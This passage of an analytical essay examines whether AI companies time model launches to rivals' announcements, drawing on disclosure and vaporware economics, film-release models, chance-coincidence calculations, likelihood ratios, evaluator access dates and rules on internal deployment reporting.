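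Firms also announce products to influence one another. Bayus, Jain and Rao modelled false announcements meant to deter competitors from developing the same product. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* adds the case of an established firm that keeps quiet about a real product because rivals would learn from an announcement that the market is promising. This "suddenware" strategy suits a firm that forecasts markets well and has little to gain from building demand early. If early demand matters more, the same firm announces its plans truthfully.

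### Avoiding a stronger rival's date

Film studios generally try to avoid opening their films at the same time as rivals. In 1998 Krider and Weinberg modelled two studios choosing opening dates in a season when the audience is largest at the start. Suppose the first weekend has an audience of 100 and the second has 60, and films that open together divide the audience in proportion to their appeal. If one film is three times as appealing as the other and both open on the first weekend, they get 75 and 25. The weaker film does better by moving to the second weekend, where it gets 60, and the stronger one stays.

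Two equally appealing films would get 50 each on the first weekend. Either studio would gain by moving its film, but each would prefer that the other move. If the second weekend had an audience of only 20, even the studio with the weaker film would stay on the first weekend, where its film would get 25.

In Belleflamme and Paolini's (2018) model, two producers can spend money to make their films more attractive before choosing release dates. Either both films open at the peak, or the producer that spent more takes the best date and the other delays. Belleflamme and Paolini tested this on more than 1,500 American films in ten countries and found that films with higher budgets opened closer to seasonal peaks.

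The same logic may not apply to AI companies. It implies that a company would choose a strong rival's launch day only if it had a strong product or if other days offered little attention, so a matched date would be a sign of confidence. But a rival's AI launch may itself create the audience, because journalists and customers are already comparing models that day. An AI model can also earn money for months after a quiet launch, whereas a film that opens badly loses much of its income. And a company can try to spoil a rival's coverage with a preview, which doesn't need to generate sales.

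### Opposite predictions about the stock

| Theory | What the firm has when it announces | Timing around a rival's event |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure with outside news | Something it could have proved earlier | Silence beforehand, then quick disclosure if the event hurts it |
| Undated evidence | Good news that may be old | No rival in the model |
| Vaporware | An unfinished product, or none | Before customers commit to the rival |
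| Film timing | A finished product | Strong products at the peak, weaker ones elsewhere |

The theories conflict most over how to interpret an announcement made just after a rival's strong launch. A firm disclosing news it had held back already had what it describes, whereas a firm trying to stop customers from leaving may be announcing because it has nothing to sell them.

The difference comes from what outsiders can check. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) assumes that managers can make verifiable announcements, while Choi and colleagues assume that making an announcement costs a firm nothing. A model that customers can use on launch day therefore fits the disclosure theories better, and a promised model fits the vaporware theories better. The o3 preview falls between them because ARC Prize had verified the model's ability, but OpenAI had no product.

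A firm's silence is ambiguous. In Dye's 1985 model, a quiet firm has either no news or mediocre news, but a firm following the suddenware strategy of not announcing a product before its launch may be quiet and about to launch something important.

### When secrecy is worth more than praise

Dye limited his 1985 model to nonproprietary information, which affects a firm's share price but not its future earnings. News of a powerful AI model is usually proprietary. Competitors can study a released model's behaviour and train their own models on its answers, and they learn even from an announcement that an approach works.

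Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give a version of the threshold equation that includes a fixed cost of disclosure. The cost can stand for whatever the firm would lose by giving up its secret. Applying their equation to the earlier example gives these thresholds:

| Value of secrecy | Threshold if *p* = 0.5 | Threshold if *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
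| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| More than 0.5 | Never discloses | Never discloses |

When secrecy is worth 0.4, the firm hides all of its bad news and most of its good news. When it is worth more than 0.5, even a firm with the best possible news stays silent, because investors value a silent firm at 0.5.

If the cost of disclosure is fixed, the best news is still the most likely to come out. In AI the cost probably rises with the model's ability, since a model that speeds up AI research is most valuable to a company whose rivals don't have it. Suppose secrecy is worth nothing for news valued below 0.8, and 0.6 for anything better. With *p* at 0.5, the firm discloses only news worth between about 0.47 and 0.8, so its launches show neither its worst work nor its best. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed predicted something similar, that companies would keep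 their best research models to themselves.

Bertomeu and colleagues also let the cost of disclosure vary from firm to firm, without outsiders knowing it. A firm with no news then behaves like one whose cost is infinite. When they fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found that costs were high on average and varied widely. Outsiders likewise can't tell whether a silent AI company has no news or is withholding it because disclosure would do the company too much harm.

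A company can sometimes get credit for what a model can do without releasing the model. Anthropic did this when it published a proof that an internal model had found. Economic models of disclosure mostly leave out this option, because the firms in them either reveal everything or say nothing.

Several other assumptions fit AI companies badly. The firms in these models want a high share price at every moment, but for most of this period OpenAI and Anthropic had no daily share price. The firms' news also stays the same while they wait, whereas an AI company can keep training its model. And the firms gain only a better valuation from disclosure, while an AI company earns revenue from a release, so it loses sales each month it waits.

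### Holding a model back for safety

Two economic models from 2026 deal directly with AI releases and give a company a different reason to wait. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a company decides how long people who defend computer systems will have a new AI model before everyone else gets it. If attackers and defenders get it at the same time, attackers keep their natural advantage, because they need only one working exploit while defenders have to test a repair and wait for users to install it. Early access gives defenders a head start, but the company loses sales until the general release.

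Landolt and colleagues find that some early access is best for both defenders and the company across the range of conditions they tried. They based the models' abilities partly on estimates from a panel of language models, so the exact length of the best window deserves little trust. The company in their analysis also has no competitors.

Commey accounts for the possibility that attackers get a comparable model elsewhere, which could happen when a rival launches one. Defenders gain a head start only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If repairs happen at rate *μ*, attackers find substitutes at rate *λ*, and the public release comes after time *τ*, the probability that defenders gain a head start is [*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*)] × [1 − e^−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*].

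With Commey's baseline of 0.95 a year for attackers, and assuming defenders need three months on average, a 63-day window gives defenders a 46% chance of a head start. That window is the time between the announcements of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5. If a rival released an equally capable model to everyone after 31 days, the chance would fall to 28%, and waiting longer would not raise it.

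The first company would then have good reason to release its own model at once. The two launches might be a day apart, but the first company would have held back its nearly finished model because it needed repairs, not to wait for its rival's launch.

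## How the cases compare and how much weight timing deserves

The table compares fourteen launches. The last column gives the explanation that best fits each one: the company held a finished model for the date, launched earlier than planned, demonstrated something unfinished, or matched the date by coincidence. Coincidence includes following the same calendar as rivals.

| Launch | Gap to rival's event | Usable that day | Best evidence of shelf time | Signs of haste | Best explanation |
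|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | No public event | Free chatbot | Almost none; testing ran up to launch | Two-week sprint | Pulled forward |
| Bard, 2023 | 1 day before Bing | Nothing for the public | Opened 43 days later | False answer in advertisement | Demonstration |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Same day as Claude and PaLM | Text, for subscribers | Trained 7 months earlier; last work undated | None clear | Coincidence |
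| GPT-4o text, 2024 | 1 day before Google I/O | Text and image questions | At most 5 days | One week of risk tests | Pulled forward |
| GPT-4o voice, 2024 | 1 day before Google I/O | Nothing | Limited trial began 78 days later | Missed its first date | Demonstration |
| Sora, 2024 | Same day as Gemini 1.5 | Nothing | Released 298 days later | None | Demonstration |
| o3, 2024 | During Gemini 2.0 releases | Nothing | Different o3 released 117 days later | None | Demonstration |
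| o3-mini, 2025 | 11 days after R1 | Full release | 0 to 14 days | None | Coincidence |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | 1 day after Gemini 3 | In Codex | At most a week | None clear | Coincidence |
| GPT-5.2, 2025 | 23 days after Gemini 3 | ChatGPT for subscribers, API | Customers had it for weeks; last work undated | Staff asked for more time | Pulled forward |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Minutes from Opus 4.6 | In Codex, no API | No dates published | API not ready | Unclear |
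| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 7 days after Anthropic's launch | In ChatGPT and Codex, no API | At most 14 days | API not ready | Coincidence |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 1 day after Google and Meta | The model | No dates published | Test scores changed twice | Coincidence |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 2026 | Hours from Opus 5.5 | Both models | No dates published | None | Coincidence |

The best explanation for any of the fourteen launches is not that the company held a finished model to match a rival's date. That remains possible for several, such as GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, because nobody has published when work on those models ended. OpenAI could also have held GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for a few days.

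The column on what people could use is the most useful. People waited at least 43 days for a product when a launch gave them nothing to use. When they could use the model at launch and the dates of its last tests are known, it had been finished for at most two weeks. The gap between a launch and the rival's event is much less informative. The best evidence that a rival caused a company to change a release date in 2025 concerns GPT-5.2, which came out more than three weeks after Gemini 3.

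Thirteen of the fourteen launches were OpenAI's. The company may time launches against rivals more often than others do, but it also has more leaks, lawsuits and press coverage, so outsiders know more about how it chose its dates. Most of these launches are in the table because someone noticed that they fell near a rival's event. Launches that aren't close to a rival's event rarely prompt an article about timing, so a list of famous cases can't show how often companies match dates on purpose.

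### How many shared dates chance produces

Suppose five developers each make 12 notable launches a year, spread at random over 250 working days. For any one launch, the other four developers have 48 launches that year. Each of those has a 249/250 chance of falling on a different day, so the chance that all 48 do is (249/250)^48, or 82.5%. The launch therefore has a 17.5% chance of sharing its day with a rival's.

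The same method gives the expected number of shared dates in a year. Five developers form ten pairs. Each pair has 12 × 12 = 144 combinations of launches, and each combination has a 1 in 250 chance of falling on the same day. That gives 10 × 144/250, or about six matches a year, even if no developer times its launches against a rival's.

Observers usually also count launches on the day before or the day after. Each rival launch then has a 247/250 chance of falling outside the three-day window, and the chance of a match rises to 44%.

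We can replace the assumed rates with counts from the *AI Model Release Tracker*, kept by the marketing company Evertune. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. If we leave out product features, changes to Google Search and wider releases of models already announced, it lists 12 launch dates each for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google between January 1 and October 21, 2026, six for Meta and three for DeepSeek. The tracker omits GPT-6 Astra, and adding it brings OpenAI to 13. The Meta count excludes a repeated entry in April 2026 for Llama 4, a 2025 model. A separate table from the research group Epoch AI agrees with Evertune's dates for eleven of the launches before June.

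These 46 launches form 807 pairs in which the two launches came from different developers. If each launch were equally likely to fall on any of the period's 210 weekdays, an average of 3.8 pairs (807/210) would share a date. Six did, on February 5, March 3, June 30, and September 1, 2 and 22. Chance alone would produce six or more in about one such period in five.

How often a launch coincides with a rival's by chance depends heavily on what counts as a launch. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted only major models and found 12 by OpenAI's rivals in the year to June 2026. Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026) counted 23 flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers between January 1 and July 16, about 18 of them not OpenAI's. Danisnewsletter's *OpenAI vs. Anthropic vs. Google* counted every product update in the second half of 2025 and found at least 120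 by Anthropic and Google.

| Count | What it includes | Rivals' launches | Days | Chance that an OpenAI launch shares its day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftAlerts | Major models | 12 | 250 | 5% |
| Segreto | Flagship text models | About 18 | 141 | 12% |
| Evertune | New models of any kind | 33 | 210 | 15% |
| danisnewsletter | All product updates | 120 or more | 132 | 60% or more |

If a new shopping feature counts as a rival event, most OpenAI launches will fall close to one. To test whether a company times its launches against rivals' announcements, an observer has to decide which developers and launches to count, and how close in time they must be, before looking at the dates.

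The Evertune dates also show which launches people forget. Seven of OpenAI's 13 model launches, including GPT-5.4 on March 5, were more than one weekday away from any other developer's launch. OpenAI famously launched GPT-4o the day before Google I/O in 2024, but Evertune lists no new OpenAI model within a week of I/O in 2026. Some close matches also go unmentioned. DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, the day after GPT-5.5, but coverage of GPT-5.5 compared its date with that of an Anthropic launch a week earlier.

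### Why launches bunch together

Companies don't spread their launches evenly, and any habit they share produces more matches. Of the 46 launches, 18 were on a Tuesday and 13 on a Thursday. If each launch kept its weekday but fell in a random week, the expected number of matches would rise from 3.8 to 4.7, and six or more would occur about a third of the time. (The weekday pattern comes from the same launches, so this slightly overstates the effect.)

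OpenAI and Anthropic, whose rivalry gets the most attention, would share an average of 1.2 dates in the period by chance. They shared two, February 5 and September 22. They would again share two or more by chance about a third of the time. OpenAI could still have matched Anthropic's date on purpose in February, but the total gives little reason to suspect a general habit, unless companies also avoid each other's dates often enough to hide it.

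Launches also cluster by hour. American AI companies often launch at about 10 a.m. Pacific time, though OpenAI scheduled GPT-6 Astra an hour later. If two companies each used that slot for half their launches, at least a quarter of their same-day launches would come within minutes of each other. If they instead spread launches evenly over an eight-hour day, only about 3% would fall in the same quarter-hour. The gap of a few minutes between the launches of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex is therefore less remarkable than it sounds.

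Launches cluster around conferences and holidays, which adds more matches. A slide by the investment firm BOND lists announcements by Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI in the week of May 19, 2025, when Google held I/O. If a quarter of all launches fell in the busiest tenth of working days, the six expected matches in the first example would become about seven. In an extreme case in December 2024, noted by BGR, Google introduced Gemini 2.0 while OpenAI was making a new announcement every day, so Google could hardly have avoided a match.

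Sometimes a company times a launch to an event other than a rival's announcement. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, a day before President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Associated Press article *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026) called the timing "not likely a coincidence". A Chinese company has obvious reasons to show its best work when the country's leader is about to speak about AI.

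Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot's domestic competitor, was also expected to release an updated model soon. DeepSeek moved V4 out of preview on July 20, the last day of the conference. The conference could explain both launches without either company reacting to the other, but the dates also fit Moonshot trying to launch before DeepSeek, or DeepSeek responding to Moonshot. We can't tell from the conference how long K3 had been ready. Moonshot could have finished it weeks earlier or hurried to finish it for the speech.

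K3 also shows that a "same day" match can depend on which source or date is used. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) gives July 16 as the release date, but China Daily (2026) gives Friday, which was July 17. The weights followed on July 27. Commey recommends recording when each model is announced, when hosted access starts, when the weights are published, and when particular groups of users can run it. An observer who can choose any of these four dates is more likely to find one that matches a rival's announcement.

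Reports that time announcements to the minute are no more reliable. Business Insider put Google's video teaser about 30 minutes before OpenAI's GPT-4o livestream, while Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tried To Steal OpenAI's Thunder* (2024) put it about 45 minutes before.

### Updating on a matched date

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one explanation is true than if another is. An observer should multiply their odds between the two explanations by this ratio.

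Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a company finished its new model more than a month before launch. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The company then launches the model on the same day as a rival's launch. If a same-day launch is twice as likely for a model finished that early as for one finished later, the odds double to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%.

Next, according to the system card, outside testers received a changed checkpoint ten days before launch. That would be unusual for a model finished a month earlier and ordinary for a fresh one. If such a late change is ten times more likely for a fresh model, the odds that the model was finished a month earlier fall to 0.05, a probability of just under 5%. The checkpoint evidence more than cancels the effect of the matched date and leaves the probability well below its starting value.

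The ratio of two needs some justification. Suppose a company with an old finished model deliberately picks a rival's date one time in five, and otherwise matches by chance 17.5% of the time. Its total chance of a match is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.175, or 34%. If companies with fresh models match only by chance, the ratio is 34/17.5, or about 1.9. Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumptions | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a match |
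|---|---|---|
| Old models matched on purpose 1 time in 5, fresh ones never | 1.9 | 33% |
| The same, but a launch within a day counts | 1.3 | 24% |
| The same as the first row, but chance matches only 5% of the time | 4.8 | 55% |
| Old models matched on purpose 1 time in 5, fresh ones 1 in 10; chance 17.5% | 1.3 | 25% |
| The same, but chance 5% | 1.7 | 29% |

A matched date is strong evidence only in the third row, where launches are rare and a company never matches a rival's date with a model it has just finished. The cases contradict the second condition. OpenAI reportedly chose GPT-4o's date because of Google's conference while its safety staff were still waiting for the final model, and Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event without a product to release. If companies deliberately match dates with just-finished or unfinished models at least half as often as with old ones,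 the ratio can't exceed two, however rare coincidences are.

An unmatched launch is also evidence, and on the first row's assumptions it should lower the probability from 20% to about 17%. The change is small, but there are many more unmatched launches than matched ones. An observer who raises their estimate after every match but never lowers it will become steadily more confident that companies are holding finished models, even if the dates are random.

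Stories about rivalry can create the same error even when launch dates don't match. S&P Global wrote in its *Generative AI Digest* (2026) that Gemini 3 "kicked off a flurry of model announcements", starting with Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025. But according to miclchen, the UK's AI Security Institute had begun testing Opus 4.5 on November 13, five days before Google released Gemini 3. Gemini 3 may have affected Anthropic's choice of launch date, but Anthropic was already preparing the launch.

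### Evaluators' access dates

The dates when outside evaluators had access to a model are usually the best public evidence of how long it went unreleased after it was finished. The first date of access shows that a working version existed by then. The last sign of remaining work, such as a test or a new checkpoint, sets the longest time the finished model could have gone unreleased.

The table applies this to seven models, mostly with dates from miclchen's compilation.

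| Model | First known outside access | Last dated sign of remaining work | Launch | Working for at least | Finished for at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 3, 2024 | September 9 | September 12 | 9 days | 3 days |
| GPT-5 | July 10, 2025 | August 1 | August 7 | 28 days | 6 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 22, 2025 | September 22 | September 29 | 7 days | 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 4, 2025 | November 12 | November 19 | 15 days | 7 days |
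| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 13, 2025 | About November 20 | November 24 | 11 days | 4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 24, 2026 | January 26 | February 5 | 12 days | 10 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2, 2026 | April 9 | April 23 | 21 days | 14 days |

None of the seven models could have waited more than two weeks after being finished, and the median is one week. This suggests that 20% was a generous starting estimate of the chance that a model waits over a month. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from few cases, adds one imaginary case of each kind. With none of seven models waiting over a month, it gives 1/9, or 11%, and a matched date with a likelihood ratio of two would raise that to 20%. A low starting estimate also fits Buck and Anders's view that companies now release most models fairly soon after training and testing them.

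The method has several weaknesses. Evaluators may test a different version from the one customers get, as OpenAI acknowledged for GPT-5.5. If a company kept training the model after the tests, it waited less time than the table's upper limit, but the test results may also not describe the released model. The upper limit also leaves out any wait before the last tests, when the model was already trained and working.

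The dates are also incomplete. miclchen included only models whose length of access had been published, and warned that these may not be typical. Companies may be more willing to publish schedules they have no reason to hide. Having access for seven days also doesn't mean that evaluators spent seven days testing. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

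Longer tests would make the dates harder to interpret, because observers could mistake time spent testing a model for time spent holding it back. If developers followed the EU code's guideline of 20 business days, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats as the minimum for even basic outside assurance, most models would exist in nearly final form at least four weeks before launch.

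### Other evidence about unreleased models

Sightings on leaderboards and in usage records rank second. They are public, often have exact dates and can appear before the launch, so they don't depend on what a company chooses to say later. The mystery chatbot that was probably GPT-4o appeared two weeks before OpenAI announced the model. But a sighting shows only that some version was running, which may be an early checkpoint or a model the company will never release under that name.

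Many sightings are also just rumours. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) reports that on August 18, 2026, people online speculated that Anthropic was testing Claude Fable 5.1 in some users' accounts. Anthropic released the model fourteen days later, which makes the rumour seem right in hindsight. The day before that speculation, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, had theorised that Anthropic had finished training a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. Outsiders couldn't check this. People remember the rumours that a launch confirms, just as they remember the launches that coincide with a rival's announcement.

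Internal documents and testimony could resolve more questions than any other source, because they can show why a company chose a date as well as how long the model had existed. They rank third because they are rare and usually arrive long after the launch. Anonymous employees may have seen only part of the decision, and lawyers quote the passages that help their clients. Executives also have reasons to exaggerate. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* named leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting as two pressures against keeping models secret. Both can reveal information about unreleased models, but boasts are likely to make the models sound better or closer to release than they are. A claim made before a launch, such as Mark Chen's remark about models as good as Gemini 3, is more useful because readers can check it against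 the released model.

Results from unreleased models come fourth, and they are excellent evidence of withheld capacity. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, a system for mathematical research, as published but unreleased in May 2026. But such results are very weak evidence of shelf time, because they don't show whether the model is close to being a product.

Legally required reports on internal use should eventually be better evidence than any of these, but for now the public learns the least from them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how laws and proposals in the United States and the European Union treat models that only a company's own staff use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use and require quarterly summaries of its risks. The summaries are confidential, omit the underlying test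 data, and are not independently verified. Some of the duties apply only when a model is used "extensively" inside the company, a term neither law defines.

The EU's rules have a different gap. Developers must write a detailed report when they put a general-purpose model on the market, but while a model is still in internal use, the main document is a high-level safety framework, which doesn't have to include the dates an outsider would want. Developers also decide for themselves which changes to a model are large enough to require a new assessment.

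Even a perfect quarterly report would miss many of these waits. If a report listed the finished models a company held on one day every 91 days, it would include a model that was held for 14 days only about 15% of the time. It would always include one held for as long as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used for 105 days before the public got a model of its class.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes more frequent and more specific disclosures. Developers would report scores on a few public tests after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner. They would also say how internal models relate to public ones and how much of their internal computing goes to each. These reports would show when large jumps in ability happened, for which launch dates are only weak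 evidence.

Companies have a serious objection, which Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. News of a training run well before release would help competitors, and a visible shift of computing power to internal use could push rivals to speed up. The proposed answer is to give sensitive details to regulators and auditors first and publish them after a short delay. The delay would matter little for judging past launches, since an observer can wait a few months to learn whether a company had a finished model.
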